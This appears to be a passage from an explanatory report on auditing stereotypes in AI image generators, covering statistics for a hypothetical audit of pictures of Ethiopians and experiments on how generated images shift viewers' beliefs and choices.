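The competence gap moved by only 0.10, from −0.60 to −0.50, and that change is far from significant. An auditor who tests each gap separately, instead of testing the change, could wrongly conclude that the mitigation removed the gap. After accounting for the design effect, the p-value is about 0.004 for the old gap and 0.016 for the new one. The audit makes eight main comparisons, so its corrected threshold is 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006, and only the old gap is significant.

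#### How much could clothing explain?

If the mitigation changes nothing except clothing, the expected change in competence is:

(0.70 − 0.20) × d

Here d is how much more competent a person looks in other clothes than in traditional dress. A change of 0.10 would imply a d of 0.20. Closing the whole gap of 0.60 would require a d of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, twice the standard deviation between pictures. An effect that large from clothing alone would be surprising.

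The auditor can roughly estimate d from the original pictures by comparing the competence ratings of the 28 Ethiopians in traditional dress with those of the 12 in other clothes. If the ratings are similar, the low ratings probably come from something other than dress, such as apparent poverty, age or expression. The auditor should also check what replaced the traditional dress, because worn T-shirts could lower competence ratings, while business suits could raise them and introduce a different cliché.

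To detect a change of 0.30 points, half the original gap, with 80% power, the auditor would need about 126 independent pictures in each of the four sets, which would again require many more scenes.

### What happens to viewers

Finding out whether viewers have changed their minds about Ethiopians requires an experiment in which different people see different pictures. Even a clear rise in competence ratings would not show this, and the BIAS map can't show it either because it concerns real groups.

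*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments on gender, with 1,881 people in the United States. Participants believed they were testing a new image generator. Most chose 12 occupations from a list and saw four pictures for each. The researchers controlled the mix of women and men in the pictures. Participants then took an Implicit Association Test, in which a higher score means a stronger association between men and brilliance.

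| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Only the stereotyped gender | 0.18 | – | – |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Only the opposite of the stereotyped gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |

Stereotyped pictures did not increase the bias. Sim and colleagues suggest that people already held the stereotype strongly, and that a few pictures were not enough to strengthen it. Pictures with equal numbers of women and men did not reduce the bias either.

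Pictures that reversed the stereotype, such as four female physicists, clearly reduced the bias in the first study. In the second, the reduction was only just significant compared with people who saw no pictures, and not significant compared with people who saw objects. In the third, it disappeared. Across the three studies, the average difference from the objects-only group was about 0.04, too small to distinguish clearly from zero. Sim and colleagues wonder whether political news in early 2025 made the third study different, but the first result may have been partly luck. The first two studies also measured stated beliefs about gender and brilliance, and the pictures had no clear effect on them.

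A mitigation that reverses stereotypes would also be unpopular. When participants in the third study chose a policy for image generators, 44% wanted the real proportions of women and men in each job, 32% wanted equal numbers, and 4% wanted pictures that went against the stereotype.

#### Which pictures people choose

Users usually publish only some of the pictures a generator gives them, so a mitigation's effect on other viewers may depend on which ones they pick. In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) collected 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults. The generators offered more stereotyped options than unstereotyped ones. Participants were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when they were offered more of them, and their existing biases also affected their choices.

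Telling people about the stereotypes could lead them to avoid ones they considered harmful, but it did not stop them from choosing ones they considered harmless. A warning label might therefore do little about sombreros or snowy Finnish forests, whereas changing the options could lead people to choose them less often. This is a prediction, because the experiments concerned sex and race rather than nationality.

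People also differ over which errors are harmful. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people about gender in image search and found that not all errors reflect stereotypes or do equal harm. A developer who fixes the most common stereotype may therefore leave the most harmful one in place.

#### Evidence closer to nationality

The nearest evidence about a regional or ethnic group comes from AlDahoul and colleagues, who showed Americans six pictures of Middle Eastern men. Some participants saw only bearded men drawn by SDXL, while others saw a mix from the model fine-tuned on varied faces. All participants then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Compared with 135 people who saw no pictures, the first group gave higher estimates and the second group gave lower ones. A similar experiment with pictures of Middle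 Eastern women and head coverings had the same result. It made no difference whether participants thought the pictures came from AI or an artist.

This is the best sign so far that less uniform pictures can change what people believe about a foreign population. But participants had to describe each man's facial hair just before they estimated how common beards are, which made the pictures hard to ignore. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts. A lower estimate is also not necessarily more accurate, and people can lower their estimate of how many Middle Eastern men have beards without seeing these men as warmer or more competent.

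To test how the invented mitigation affects viewers, the auditor could repeat the earlier proposed experiment on beliefs, showing one group the old pictures of Ethiopians, another the new ones, and a third only objects. The auditor could also measure beliefs both before and after viewing, as in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In that study, 100 participants judged who was more likely to be a financial manager before and after half of them saw Stable Diffusion's pictures and the other half saw fractals. Measuring the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect, although it may also reveal to participants what the researchers are looking for.

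Sim and colleagues calculated that 176 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power. Three groups would require 528 people, more than twice the 240 in the invented audit's panels. Surveying the participants again a few weeks later would show whether any change in their beliefs about Ethiopians had lasted.
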